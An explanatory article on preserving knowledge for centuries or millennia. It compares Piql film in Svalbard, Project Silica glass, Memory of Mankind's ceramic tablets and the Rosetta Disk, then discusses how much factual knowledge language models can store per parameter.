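Like the designers of server memory, Piql spreads out each group of symbols, both across the frame and over several frames, so that a scratch damages only a few symbols in each group. The decoder can recover the data even if entire frames are missing. These measures don't protect against a fire that destroys the reel, because the extra symbols burn along with the data.

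### What a finder would have to do

Each reel begins with a section that anyone can read with a light and a magnifying glass. It names the owner of the data and describes the layout of the frames, the number of bits in each dot and the method of error correction. A table of contents gives the position, size and checksum of every file. The reading instructions come next and include the decoding program's source code and the file format specifications, printed as ordinary text. The opening section and the table of contents are repeated at the end of the reel in case the start is damaged. GitHub's reels also carry a guide in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi and Spanish.

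Piql sets out the steps in its retrieval guide:

1. Read the instructions by eye.
2. Build the decoding software. Someone has to type in or scan the printed source code, and needs a compiler that can turn it into a working program.
3. Photograph the frames. Any camera that can resolve the dots will do. Piql's own scanner uses about three camera pixels for the width of each dot.
4. Run the decoder on the photographs. It lines up the dots using marks in the corners of each frame, compares their shades with a printed strip of known greys, corrects the errors and joins the pieces.
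5. Open the files with the help of the format specifications.

Piql's scanner takes an hour and a half to scan a reel, or about 12 days for all 188 reels in GitHub's deposit. Someone who found the reels and photographed them with an ordinary camera, at ten seconds per frame, would need about a week for each reel and nearly four years for the whole deposit.

PC Gamer's *GitHub has a copy of every open source project in its database* quotes the guide on GitHub's reels as saying that decoding them without a computer would be "very tedious and difficult". A person who noted one dot per second, day and night, would need over three months for a frame and about 18,000 years for a reel, not counting error correction.

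Piql also lets customers encrypt their data before it goes onto film, in which case the key has to last as long as the film.

### Where the thousand years come from

Nobody has watched polyester film age for a thousand years. Laboratories heat samples to several temperatures, record how long each takes to fail, and extrapolate to room temperature. They assume, as ISO (1998) sets out for plastics, that the logarithm of the time to failure follows a straight line when plotted against 1/T:

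ln t = a + b / T

Here t is the time to failure, T is the temperature in kelvin, and a and b are constants determined from the tests. This is a form of the Arrhenius equation.

Suppose a film fails after 200 days at 80 °C and after 80 days at 90 °C. Extending the line through these two points gives a life of about 430 years at 21 °C. If the hotter sample had lasted 90 days instead of 80, the estimate would be about 180 years. That ten-day difference shortens the forecast by about 250 years, which is why laboratories test at more than two temperatures. The forecast also assumes that the line stays straight, and it can be badly wrong if a different reaction dominates at lower temperatures. Energiforsk's *Use limitations and possibilities of Arrhenius based extrapolations for LTO studies* (2026) examines the same method for Nordic nuclear operators, who need to know when cables and seals will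 fail.

Norner, a Norwegian plastics laboratory, ran Piql's tests. Its *Data storage for the coming generations* (2022) puts the life of the film and its packaging at close to 1,000 years at 21 °C and 50% humidity. Norner has an interest in the result, since Piql is its client and it helped develop the packaging. Piql long claimed 500 years, and still does on some of its pages.

The Image Permanence Institute, an American research laboratory, provides independent evidence. Bigourdan's *Film Storage Studies* gives the institute's estimates of how long film bases last at 20 °C and 50% humidity, which are about 1,000 years for polyester but only 40 for the triacetate used in many older films. The institute also kept samples at 50 °C and 20 °C for ten years, and the results did not conflict with the forecasts. The test would have exposed a gross error, but ten years at room temperature are weak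 evidence about the condition of film after more than 800 years. The estimate also covers only the polyester, not the gelatine and silver on top, which are vulnerable to threats such as mould and air pollution.

All these figures are for room temperature, and a frozen mine is colder. In the example above, cooling the film from 21 °C to 0 °C would make it last about 20 times as long. Judging by the chemistry alone, it seems reasonable to expect film to last several centuries in the mine.

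### Writing in glass

Microsoft's Project Silica stores data inside glass plates 120 millimetres square and 2 millimetres thick. A laser focuses pulses lasting a few hundred femtoseconds (less than a trillionth of a second) on points inside the plate. The intense light changes the glass at each point but leaves the surface intact. Each changed spot is called a voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel. The machine can write hundreds of layers, 6 or 7 micrometres apart, by moving the focus up or down.

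The team published its latest results in *Nature* in February 2026. It used two kinds of voxel. In fused silica, a very pure and expensive glass, each voxel is a tiny elongated void that affects light differently depending on the light's polarisation. The void can have any of eight orientations, so each voxel stores three bits. In borosilicate glass, which is used in oven doors, each voxel slows light by one of four amounts and so stores two bits.

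The laser fires 10 million times per second and makes one voxel with each pulse. After allowing for reading errors, the team counts 85% of the raw bits in fused silica as usable, so the speed is about

10,000,000 × 3 × 0.85 ≈ 25.5 million bits per second

At the published speed of 25.6 megabits per second, one laser beam takes over two weeks to fill a plate. The table compares this with film.

| Medium | Capacity | Writing speed | Time to fill |
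|---|---|---|---|
| Piql film, one reel | 0.12 TB | 320 Mbit/s | 50 minutes |
| Fused silica, one beam | 4.84 TB | 25.6 Mbit/s | 17.5 days |
| Borosilicate, one beam | 2.02 TB | 18.4 Mbit/s | 10 days |
| Borosilicate, four beams | 2.02 TB | 65.9 Mbit/s | 2.8 days |

Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026) gives the highest speed and the highest capacity together, but the two figures are for different kinds of glass. Five plates of fused silica would hold GitHub's entire 2020 deposit. The team's simulations suggest that 16 or more beams could write at once without overheating the glass.

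The claimed lifetime is more than 10,000 years. The team heated borosilicate plates to between 440 and 500 °C, measured how fast the voxels faded, and extrapolated to 10,000 years at 290 °C. No archive is that hot, so the estimate has a large margin, which the film estimate lacks. But it accounts only for heat, not for mechanical stress or chemical corrosion, as project leader Richard Black acknowledges (Dumé, 2026, *Laser-written glass plates could store data for thousands of years*).

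Glass is harder to read than film. A microscope photographs the plate one layer at a time, and because neighbouring voxels blur into one another, a trained machine-learning model has to work out their values. The model consists of so many numbers that someone who found the plate could hardly copy it from a printed page. They could train a new one if the plate included enough voxels with known values, but this would take far more skill than photographing a strip of film.

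The system is not for sale, though trial plates hold the film *Superman*, some music and 6,000 GitHub projects. The research ended in 2025, and Black (2026), in *Project Silica*, told a meeting at the Library of Congress that the laser was the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product. Rosenthal (2026), in *Microsoft's Project Silica*, admires the engineering but expects it to fail in the market. Femtosecond lasers will become cheap only if they sell in large numbers, and archives are too small a market. Tape, the main archival medium, earned less than 2% as much revenue as hard disks in 2021. Customers also have a tape system that works, and little reason to pay more now to save money in fifty years.

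Two other materials are at an earlier stage. The German company Cerabyte has demonstrated a prototype that records data as microscopic holes in a ceramic layer on glass. DNA storage has reached a few paying customers. In 2023 the French company Biomemory offered one-kilobyte cards for 1,000 euros, and in December 2025 the American company Atlas Data Storage announced a much larger commercial service. Anyone who found the DNA would need a sequencing machine and fresh chemicals to read it.

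### In a solar storm and after a collapse

Svalbard lies at 78 degrees north, where auroras are common, but a geomagnetic storm cannot harm film, and the archive uses no electricity.

The vault would be of little use during the blackout, because it is not open to anyone and the nearest suitable scanner may be a flight away. The film would be needed only if GitHub's servers and all the other copies were permanently lost. GitHub's other partners, including the Internet Archive and the France-based Software Heritage, keep copies that are more recent than the film and include each project's history.

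Even then, the film would restore only the code as it stood in February 2020. GitHub's *FAQ* describes a plan to review the programme every five years and decide whether to take another snapshot, but nobody can update the reels already in the mine. Much of the deposited software also relies on other software, which the archive includes only if it was public on GitHub or included in the project that uses it.

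The data would be harder to use after a long collapse, because the survivors might have no computers. They could read the parts of the Tech Tree that GitHub printed as ordinary text, but these are mostly existing books and articles written for people in an industrial society. Arctic World Archive's *The GitHub Tech Tree* quotes GitHub's description of the Tech Tree as "not so much a guide as a collection of resources". Wikipedia must be stored as digital code rather than printed text, since two extra reels have far too few frames for millions of printed articles.

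The archive is therefore most useful to a society that has lost its data but still has computers and cameras, or has rebuilt them. People without computers would get more from text they can read by eye on ceramic or metal.

Survivors would also have to know that the vault exists. GitHub's *Greatest Hits* says that people may forget the vault or be unable to reach it. The company therefore gave film copies of about 17,000 popular projects to the Bodleian Library in Oxford, the Bibliotheca Alexandrina in Egypt and Stanford's libraries in California. These copies are much easier to find, but they include only a small part of the millions of projects in the mine.

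### How safe the mountain is

The nearby Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which stores 1.4 million samples of crop seeds, shows how the plan could go wrong. Its designers had expected the permafrost alone to keep the entrance tunnel dry, but in autumn 2016, less than ten years after the vault opened, water ran in after unusually warm and wet weather and froze there. It did not reach the seeds. Norway has since rebuilt the tunnel to make it watertight and improved the drainage.

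Svalbard is warming faster than lower latitudes, as Schad, Kulhanek and colleagues (2026), in *The Phanerozoic paleoclimate archive in Svalbard*, note. GitHub expects the warming to affect only the outermost few metres of permafrost in the foreseeable future. That is plausible for the coming decades, but the vault is supposed to last much longer. A change in surface temperature spreads into rock over a distance of roughly

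L = √(κt)

where t is the time and κ, the thermal diffusivity, is about 32 square metres per year for typical rock. This gives 56 metres after a century and nearly 180 metres after a thousand years. Melting ice would slow the heat down, and warmer permafrost can still be frozen. GitHub and Piql variously put the archive 250, 300 or 350 metres inside the mountain, and part of that may be distance along the tunnel. Over the full thousand years, though, the film might well spend some time in a mine that is no longer frozen.

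Warmth alone would do little harm, because the tests assumed 21 °C. Water is the greater danger, since wet gelatine swells and grows mould. The film is in sealed foil bags, and the tunnel slopes down from the chamber to the entrance so that water runs out. Someone still has to keep the tunnel open and the drains clear. Store Norske does this now, but it closed its last coal mine on Svalbard in 2025, and nobody can promise that it or a successor will maintain Mine 3 for centuries. The 2,900 or so residents depend on the mainland for food and fuel, so a collapse there could empty the town.

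Piql's staff call Svalbard one of the most geopolitically stable places on Earth, and GitHub describes it as demilitarised. The treaty of 1920 gave Norway sovereignty, allowed citizens of the other signatory states to do business there, and banned naval bases, fortifications and any warlike use of the islands. Germany was a party to the treaty when its warships shelled Longyearbyen in 1943 and its troops burned much of the town. Norway now belongs to NATO, and a Russian state company runs the settlement of Barentsburg, about 40 kilometres from the mine. Brooks (2026) asks in *Is Svalbard still a safe haven for the world’s seeds?* whether anywhere is truly secure.

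A dispute could close the islands to visitors for years, though an attack on the film itself seems unlikely. The film's long life would not protect against a closure or a rockfall in the only tunnel to all 188 reels. A second full set in another country would guard against both, and Piql could write it in about a week with a single machine.

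## Memory of Mankind and the Rosetta Disk

Someone who found GitHub's film in the Arctic would need a camera and a computer to read most of it. Memory of Mankind and the Rosetta Disk store their pages as tiny but ordinary text, so a finder needs only a lens. Memory of Mankind is a collection of ceramic tablets in an Austrian salt mine, and the Rosetta Disk is a nickel disk small enough to hold in one hand. Neither uses electricity, and a solar storm could not harm either. But readable text takes up far more room than encoded data, so their makers have had to leave out nearly everything.

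### Ceramic tablets in a salt mine

Martin Kunze, who makes vases and plates for tourists in the Austrian town of Gmunden, made the first ceramic tablet for his Memory of Mankind collection in 2012. *The Time Capsule That's as Big as Human History* (Paterniti, 2018) traces the idea to a book by Alan Weisman about what would remain if people vanished. Weisman gave ceramics the best chance of lasting. Kunze also worried that a solar storm or a grid failure could destroy what people keep in the cloud, leaving little writing except the lettering on steel pots and sewer pipes.

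Each tablet is a tile 20 centimetres square. Memory of Mankind's *How is information kept legible for 1 million years* describes two ways of recording material on it. Kunze prints photographs and illustrations in ceramic stains at 300 dots per inch, much as a colour laser printer would. For text and line drawings he uses "ceramic microfilm", black-and-white lettering so small that five lines fit into a millimetre. A 10× magnifying glass is enough to read it.

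The stated capacity of a tile is up to 5 million characters, or five 400-page books, which seems high for one side. At five lines per millimetre, a tile has room for 1,000 lines, so each line would have to hold 5,000 characters, each 0.04 millimetres wide. Letters in an ordinary book are about twice as wide relative to their line spacing, so the figure is probably based on very narrow lettering or text on both sides.

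The tablets sit in crates in a cavern in the salt mine at Hallstatt, about two kilometres inside the mountain. Rock salt under pressure flows like an extremely thick liquid, and here it creeps into any empty space at about 2 centimetres per year. Paterniti describes an opening two and a half feet wide, or 76 centimetres, which would close in

76 cm / 2 cm per year = 38 years

Kunze's own estimate in 2018 was about 40 years. After that, the salt should keep out water and, above all, people. He expects the salt to carry the archive to the surface over hundreds of thousands of years.

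Memory of Mankind calculates that the mountain and an ice sheet 5 kilometres thick would together press on the tablets with about a fifth of the pressure that would crush them. The ice alone would contribute

917 kg/m³ × 9.8 m/s² × 5,000 m ≈ 45 million pascals

Fired ceramic can typically withstand several hundred million pascals if the pressure is even, so the claim is plausible. But ceramic breaks much more easily when it bends, and salt may not flow evenly around a stack of crates. Some tablets could well snap, though whoever finds them could still read the pieces.

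### How finders are meant to locate and understand it

Kunze gives contributors and visitors a ceramic token, a little larger than a silver dollar, that serves as a map to the archive. One side shows the outline of Europe with two lines that cross at Hallstatt, and the other shows the shape of the lake there and a cube that stands for the salt mine. According to Memory of Mankind's *How can MOM ever be discovered in the future*, finders using the map would have to reconstruct old coastlines, measure positions as accurately as satellites do, detect the archive inside the salt with seismic instruments, and work out when Kunze fired the token.

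The dating method is thermoluminescence. Natural radioactivity knocks electrons loose in the crystals of a ceramic, and flaws in the crystals trap some of them. Heating the ceramic frees these electrons, and they give off light. Since firing at 1,200 °C emptied the traps, the amount of light reveals the dose of radiation since then:

age = total dose / dose per year

Finders can use the age to work out which coastline to reconstruct. However, the traps usually fill up within a few hundred thousand years, so this dating method would stop working well before the million years that Memory of Mankind is supposed to last.

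The map is deliberately difficult because Kunze wants only a society with at least roughly today's knowledge to find the archive. Survivors of a collapse could read the tablets with a simple magnifying glass, but he did not design the tokens for them.

The project also tries to keep the archive from being forgotten. Memory of Mankind's *Every 50 years* calls for token holders to meet every half-century, starting in 2070, to check whether people still know what the archive contains and decide whether it needs additions. Kunze estimates that the cavern will close about 12 years before the first meeting, so any additions would require new digging.

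Finders may not know any present-day language, so the plan includes thousands of labelled pictures of objects and situations, along with dictionaries and grammars. Kunze's first tablet gives its date using astronomical events, in case nobody can read the numbers.

By 2018 he had made more than 500 tablets, in about 50 crates, and a few years later the total was around 750. *MOM*, a web page about the archive at Hallstatt, mentions a plan for millions of tablets. At the early rate of about 83 a year, the project would add only about 3,300 in the 40 years before the salt closes the cavern.

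### Fourteen thousand pages on a nickel disk

*The Rosetta Disk* (Kelly, 2000) observed that it is easy to make millions of copies at once but very hard to make one that lasts for centuries. Kelly was then helping the Long Now Foundation develop a disk that would last for thousands of years. Brewster Kahle had proposed the format at the Getty meeting of 1998, and the foundation presented the finished version ten years later.

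The disk is three inches across and has nearly 14,000 pages on it. The Long Now Foundation's *Very Long-Term Backup* describes it as a nickel cast of a silicon mould. The makers etched tiny images of the pages into the silicon and deposited nickel on top, so the text stands about 100 nanometres above the surface of the metal. Each page is 0.4 millimetres across. The Rosetta Project, the foundation's language archive, recommends a magnification of 650, at which a page appears

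0.4 mm × 650 = 260 mm

across, or larger than a page in most books. Other accounts from the foundation give 500 or 750. Any of these takes a good laboratory microscope. The best surviving microscope by Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who discovered bacteria in the 17th century, magnifies only about 270 times.

Kahle originally proposed 350,000 pages. To fit on one side of the disk, each page would have to be about 0.11 millimetres across, with letter strokes thinner than a wavelength of visible light. Reading them would require an electron microscope. The Rosetta Project chose to keep the pages readable with an optical microscope, which limits the disk to about 30,000 pages.

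The disk's contents follow the example of the Rosetta Stone, which carries one decree in Greek and in two Egyptian scripts. Scholars could read the Greek, which helped them decipher the hieroglyphs. The disk covers about 1,500 languages and includes over 1,000 translations of the opening of Genesis. According to Momméja, it also has the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, descriptions of grammar and pronunciation, and Swadesh lists, which give the words for the same basic concepts in each language. Someone who knew one of these languages could use the parallel texts to start deciphering the others.

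The foundation planned to make many copies and spread them around the world. The Rosetta Project's *Very Long-Term Backup* reports that in 2008 it had five prototypes and gave one to the Oliver Wilke Foundation. It later made a numbered edition for its lifetime members. An early version with 6,000 pages has been on comet 67P since 2016, when the European Space Agency's Rosetta probe ended its mission there, and another copy reached the Moon in 2024. The copies in space are safe from almost anything that happens on Earth, but very few people will ever be able to fetch them.

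The disk also comes as a pendant two centimetres across. The pendant holds only about 1,000 pages, so its makers had to reduce the contents again, according to the Rosetta Project's *Rosetta Wearable Disk*. Gizmodo remarked that one would expect copies meant for redundancy to be cheap and easy to get.

### How much would fit, and what it would cost

*A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb, 2022) puts the number of books in the world at 30 million and the number of journal articles at 84.5 million. The book figure comes from a database of ISBNs, the identification numbers that publishers adopted around 1970, so it misses many older titles.

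The table assumes 2,500 characters per page, 400 pages per book and 10 pages per article. English Wikipedia has about 30 billion characters of text, and 15 million books is a reasonable size for a large national library. Each tablet holds 2,000 pages and each disk 14,000.

| Collection | Tablets | Cost at €100 each | Disks | Cost at $25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia, text only | 6,000 | €600,000 | 860 | $21 million |
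| 84.5 million journal articles | 420,000 | €42 million | 60,000 | $1.5 billion |
| National library, 15 million books | 3 million | €300 million | 430,000 | $11 billion |
| 30 million books | 6 million | €600 million | 860,000 | $21 billion |

The costs are very rough. Memory of Mankind prices personal tablets by the wealth of the buyer's country, and in 2018 they ranged from about €2 in Malawi to €600 in Switzerland. The €100 figure is a value in that range. The $25,000 figure is the cost of each of the five prototype disks, according to Enterprise Storage Forum's *Storage That Really Lasts*. Much of that paid for eight years of research and design. Further casts of the same pages should cost less, but every disk with different pages would need a new mould.

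Time would be a bigger obstacle than money to storing Wikipedia on tablets. At his early rate, Kunze would need about 72 years to make the six thousand tablets required, nearly twice as long as the cavern will stay open. Storing a national library at that rate would take 36,000 years.

If all 750 existing tablets were full of microfilm text, they would hold 3,750 books, or one in 8,000 of the 30 million. Most tablets hold far less. A Rosetta Disk holds the equivalent of 35 books, or about one in 860,000. By contrast, all 30 million would fit on three ordinary 20-terabyte hard disks at the 2 megabytes per book that Ezell and his co-authors allow, though those disks might not start after ten years on a shelf.

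The disk holds about 300 pages per square centimetre, compared with 5 on the tablet. The main trade-off between the two designs is between storage density and the magnification needed to read them. Halving the height and width of the letters fits four times as many pages in the same area, but the reader then needs twice the magnification. Above a certain magnification, a village lens-grinder could no longer make the reading instrument.

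### Who decides what goes in

Memory of Mankind's *What gets selected for MOM* divides the collection into three parts. The first is a planned automatic collection of daily editorials from major newspapers in every country, which the project hopes will avoid bias. Institutions choose the second part, which includes doctoral theses, prize-winning work and descriptions of nuclear waste sites. The third part comes from individuals. Anyone can submit text for free or pay for a tablet of their own design.

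Kunze does little to control what individuals contribute. He told Paterniti that he had transferred much of the material from the website without knowing exactly what was in it. According to Memory of Mankind, UNESCO and other institutions were uneasy about this at first, partly because accounts of thousands of weddings might fill the archive. Archaeologists replied that many such accounts would show how important weddings were. Linguists added that accounts of the same kind of event in many languages are excellent material for decipherment.

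These are good answers to the complaint about weddings, but letting anyone contribute does not produce a representative sample. Contributors have to hear of the project, and they need internet access and time to write. Newspapers have to agree to take part, and their editorials mostly reflect the views of professional journalists. The institutional contributions that the project lists first include a prize from the University of Vienna and a German poetry award.

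The Long Now Foundation had much less room and chose everything itself. It included Genesis because so many translations already existed, largely thanks to Christian missionaries, so languages that missionaries neglected are at a disadvantage. The disk's 1,500 languages are about a fifth of those spoken today. Many of the rest have few speakers and little written material, so the languages most at risk are also the hardest to include.

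In *The Digital Dark Age*, a master's thesis at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, Alexandrovici (2025) objects that the disk repeats the exclusions of earlier archives. The emphasis on lasting thousands of years makes its contents seem timeless, although a few people chose them in one place and decade. Ezell and his co-authors make a similar point about the Golden Record, a disc of sounds and images that NASA put on the two Voyager probes in 1977. To correct this, they suggest involving social scientists and collecting unwritten knowledge from underrepresented groups.

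That would improve the selection, but at this scale no method can remove the problem. Memory of Mankind is asking for help to store the 1,000 most important books. These would fill 200 tablets, which is well within the project's means, but whoever draws up the list will have to choose about one book in every 30,000.

### Backup or symbol

Alexandrovici calls the Rosetta Disk a "cultural talisman" that makes the fear of losing digital records easier to bear without solving the problem. She argues that it recreates the unreadability it is meant to prevent, because hardly anyone can consult it. She also thinks such objects make digital loss seem inevitable, when it often results from decisions about money and maintenance that people could change.

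The makers accept much of this. The Rosetta Project describes the disk as a way to draw attention to obsolescence, and Kelly wrote of only a "minimal backup of human languages". Memory of Mankind states that it is "not a backup of our knowledge". It reasons that anyone able to find the archive will know at least as much as people do now. They will have their own physics, but they may want to know how people today built their instruments and why they believed their results. For the same reason, the project will not store all of Wikipedia, which would in any case be out of date as soon as Kunze fired the tablets. But the sign in the mine describes the archive as a "physical and analogue backup of our age".

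Neither archive is close to being an adequate backup of general knowledge, but this matters less for small, carefully chosen collections. The Rosetta Disk has about nine pages for each language, enough for a word list, a sample text and a sketch of the grammar. If a language dies out and its other records disappear, those pages could let a linguist read an inscription in it. The location of a nuclear waste store, which people may need for many thousands of years, fits on one Memory of Mankind tablet. Sofie Tunbrant of SKB, the Swedish nuclear waste company, supports Memory of Mankind as a complement to archives and markers at the sites.

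### What clay tablets and inscriptions suggest

Kunze points to Babylonian clay tablets as proof that his material lasts. In Library Innovation Lab's *Martin Kunze & Steffen Hellmold*, he calls his own tablets "just a modern form" of them. He now also works on digital storage at Cerabyte, which he co-founded, because analogue tablets hold only text and images. He had earlier tried making porcelain records, with little success.

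The survival of cuneiform tablets is good evidence that clay lasts, but weaker evidence that a plan to preserve records for the distant future will work. Museums hold roughly half a million of these tablets, but most scribes were not writing for distant generations. They left many tablets to dry in the sun, and water can turn dried clay back into mud. Fires sometimes saved them. When enemies burned the Assyrian capital Nineveh in 612 BC, the heat hardened much of the royal library's clay, but its wax-covered writing boards were lost.

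Some records that no selection committee would have picked have also survived by chance. At Athribis in Egypt, archaeologists have found pottery fragments with tax lists, delivery notes and children's school exercises, and idw quotes the Egyptologist Christian Leitz on how directly they show everyday life. This supports Kunze's decision to accept ordinary people's stories. However, someone designing a tablet to last forever has a reason to impress future readers, unlike a tax collector two thousand years ago.

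Texts that survived were not always read, either. SciTechDaily reports that researchers left a large collection of cuneiform tablets at Denmark's National Museum mostly unexamined for decades. Few people can read the script, and many tablets are badly worn. The University of Würzburg's *AI reads cuneiform* (2026) describes a new tool that helps specialists identify the signs on such tablets. Scholars were able to decipher cuneiform because they had parallel texts, above all a Persian king's trilingual inscription on a cliff at Behistun. Linear A, a script from ancient Crete, has no such parallel and few surviving texts, and nobody has deciphered it. The word lists and labelled pictures in the modern archives address this problem.

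Neither project has anything like the numbers that helped ancient records survive. Memory of Mankind cites estimates that between 0.1% and 1% of the texts of antiquity are known today. Suppose that each copy of a text has a chance p of lasting that long, and that the copies fare independently. For an even chance that at least one survives, the number of copies must be

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p)

This comes to 69 copies if p is 1% and 693 if it is 0.1%. A tablet in a sealed salt mine should be far more likely to survive than a scroll in a Roman house, but if the mine floods or nobody finds it, all its tablets are lost together.

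Duplicate tablets may preserve some of the archive if the main collection is lost. Kunze makes two copies of a tablet and sends one to the person who designed it, according to Brown (2013), in *Memory of Mankind*. These copies end up on walls, in attics and eventually in rubbish tips in many countries, as ancient pottery did. If 500 of them each had a 1% chance of being found in two thousand years, archaeologists would find about five, though quite possibly all five would record personal events such as weddings.

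## Language models as stores of knowledge

Unlike a Rosetta Disk, which preserves nearly 14,000 pages word for word, a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots) preserves little exact wording. But a small one fits on a USB stick and can answer questions on almost any subject, and some people keep one for emergencies. Far more use models that run in a company's data centres, and a blackout could cut them off from a source of knowledge they now consult every day.

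### What a hosted model depends on

A chatbot's model usually runs on specialised chips in a data centre rather than on the user's own computer. If the data centre loses power, the network fails or the owner shuts the service down, the user can't get answers, even if their computer still works. A repair shop that had replaced its manuals with a chatbot would then have no instructions to consult.

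Hosted models could also disappear permanently. A model consists mainly of its parameters, billions of numbers set during training, and companies such as OpenAI and Google keep their best models' parameters secret. Copies of a model may exist on several continents, but one company controls them all, as one storage provider controlled Nine PBS's files.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, describes how the knowledge of whole research communities now flows from the open web into a few of these models. This does not harm the record while the original papers and web pages survive, but there are signs that AI is weakening some of the sites that hold them.

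### Fewer readers, fewer questions and fewer archived pages

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views on Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% compared with the same months of 2024. According to FlowingData (2025), Marshall Miller of the foundation blamed generative AI and social media, and singled out search engines that answer questions directly, often with Wikipedia's content. *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* cites a Pew Research Center finding that users clicked a link in Google's AI summary in only 1% of searches. 404 Media reported that the foundation fears fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteer editors and donors.

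The 8% figure may overstate the change. The foundation tightened its bot filter after a suspicious surge of traffic from Brazil in May 2025, and its published chart uses the revised counts only from April 2025 onwards. Some of the missing readers could therefore be bots that the old filter would have counted as people. Bots add to the cost of running the site but do not donate. According to Pew Research Center, they viewed Wikipedia more than 88 billion times in 2025, or about 240 million times a day, which is nearly half the average number of daily human views over the past decade.

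The evidence is stronger for Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In 2024 Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about a quarter relative to those sites. Programmers posted around 200,000 new questions in a busy month in the mid-2010s and a few thousand in December 2025. The decline began before ChatGPT, and some users blamed strict moderation. But a programmer who solves a problem in a private chat leaves no public answer for others to find or an archive to copy.

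AI has also made publishers wary of web archives. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine can save a page only if the website allows its crawler. By April 2026, 241 sites refused, including those of 23 news organisations, according to a Wired count cited by Fortune (2026). In June, Nieman Lab counted 340 local news outlets that blocked the Archive (*340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive*). The New York Times told Nieman Lab that the Wayback Machine gives AI companies unauthorised access to the newspaper's articles, according to Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*.

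That fear has some basis. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* cites a 2023 Washington Post analysis that found data from the Archive in major AI training sets. But The Guardian restricted the Archive's access without having documented any AI company taking its articles through the Archive, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. The Internet Archive says it limits how fast anyone can download pages and watches for new scraping methods.

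Blocking the crawler prevents the Archive from making an independent copy of an article that could outlast the publisher. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in an area of New York State with little local news, relies on archived articles from outlets that no longer exist. In *Wayback Machine Director* (2026), the Archive's Mark Graham recalls a researcher who found material in its collection that was missing from the archives of the researcher's own organisation.

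### How a model stores a fact

A language model calculates which token, a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. During training, a program shows the model real text and adjusts its parameters slightly to make the correct next token more likely. If many training documents mention that Oslo is the capital of Norway, these adjustments add up until the model reliably completes "The capital of Norway is" with "Oslo". The fact is stored across many parameters, which also help to store many other facts.

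Much of this storage takes place in parts of the model called feed-forward layers. Li summarises research that treats them as a kind of memory with keys and values. In simplified form, each layer calculates

output = Σ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here x is a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Each key kᵢ is also a list of numbers, and the product kᵢ · x is large when the key matches x. The function f suppresses weak matches, and the layer adds vᵢ to its output when kᵢ matches. After "The capital of Norway is", the layer adds the values for the matching keys, which makes "Oslo" more likely.

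Language models take longer to learn facts that appear rarely in their training text. For three years, Li asked new models about Hackergame, a computer-security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o described the right kind of contest but invented the names of its challenges. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from the 2023 contest.

### How many bits fit in a parameter

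Researchers measure a model's capacity by training it on facts that it cannot work out from anything else. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. A university picked from a list of 300 carries

log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits

because that many yes-or-no questions would identify it. Adding up such figures gives about 48 bits per person, not counting the name. The two researchers then calculated how many bits a model must have stored to reproduce the facts as accurately as it did.

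Models of many sizes and designs levelled off at about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but only after each fact had appeared about 1,000 times in training, in varied wording. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Even models without feed-forward layers came close to 2 bits after enough training, so other parts of a model can evidently store facts too.

Other experiments give different numbers. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings and measured how much further each string could be compressed with the model's help. They found an average of 3.5 bits per parameter at ordinary precision and 3.8 at double precision. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits per parameter for adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers add to a finished model.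 *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for models that had to memorise random labels.

The common range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter is therefore not fixed. The 2-bit figure is the most relevant to storing knowledge, because Allen-Zhu and Li tested facts that a user could retrieve by asking a question.

### Seven billion parameters beside Wikipedia

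At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold

7 × 10⁹ × 2 / 8 = 1.75 × 10⁹ bytes

or 1.75 gigabytes of facts. Its file is much larger, about 14 gigabytes, because developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits. To fit a model into less memory, people round the parameters to fewer bits, which engineers call quantisation. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits cost no capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. The table compares the results with the text-only Wikipedia that Off the Grid Vault, a seller of emergency archives, offers.

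| File | Size | What it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 14 GB | 1.75 GB of facts |
| The same model, 8-bit | 7 GB | 1.75 GB of facts |
| The same model, 4-bit | 3.5 GB | 0.6 GB of facts |
| English Wikipedia without images | About 22 GB | The text of the articles, word for word |

Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits are more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They estimate that these contain 20.5 billion words, so their claim is true only if the text averages less than about 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. That is possible if most words connect facts or repeat them, but nobody has measured it. Li cites a less optimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues, who calculated that memorising every fact in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, would take about a trillion parameters.

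The model could not store English Wikipedia word for word. Even a very good compression program needs roughly one bit for each of Wikipedia's 30 billion or so characters, or about 30 billion bits in total. The model could hold about half that at 2 bits per parameter, and 25 billion bits at 3.5 bits per parameter.

Real models also fall well short of their capacity for useful facts. Most facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times in the training text, and much of that text is of little value. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than without the junk if each fact appeared 100 times, but only 1.3 times less if each appeared 1,000 times. Putting a label, such as a website's name, in front of the useful text also greatly reduced the loss.

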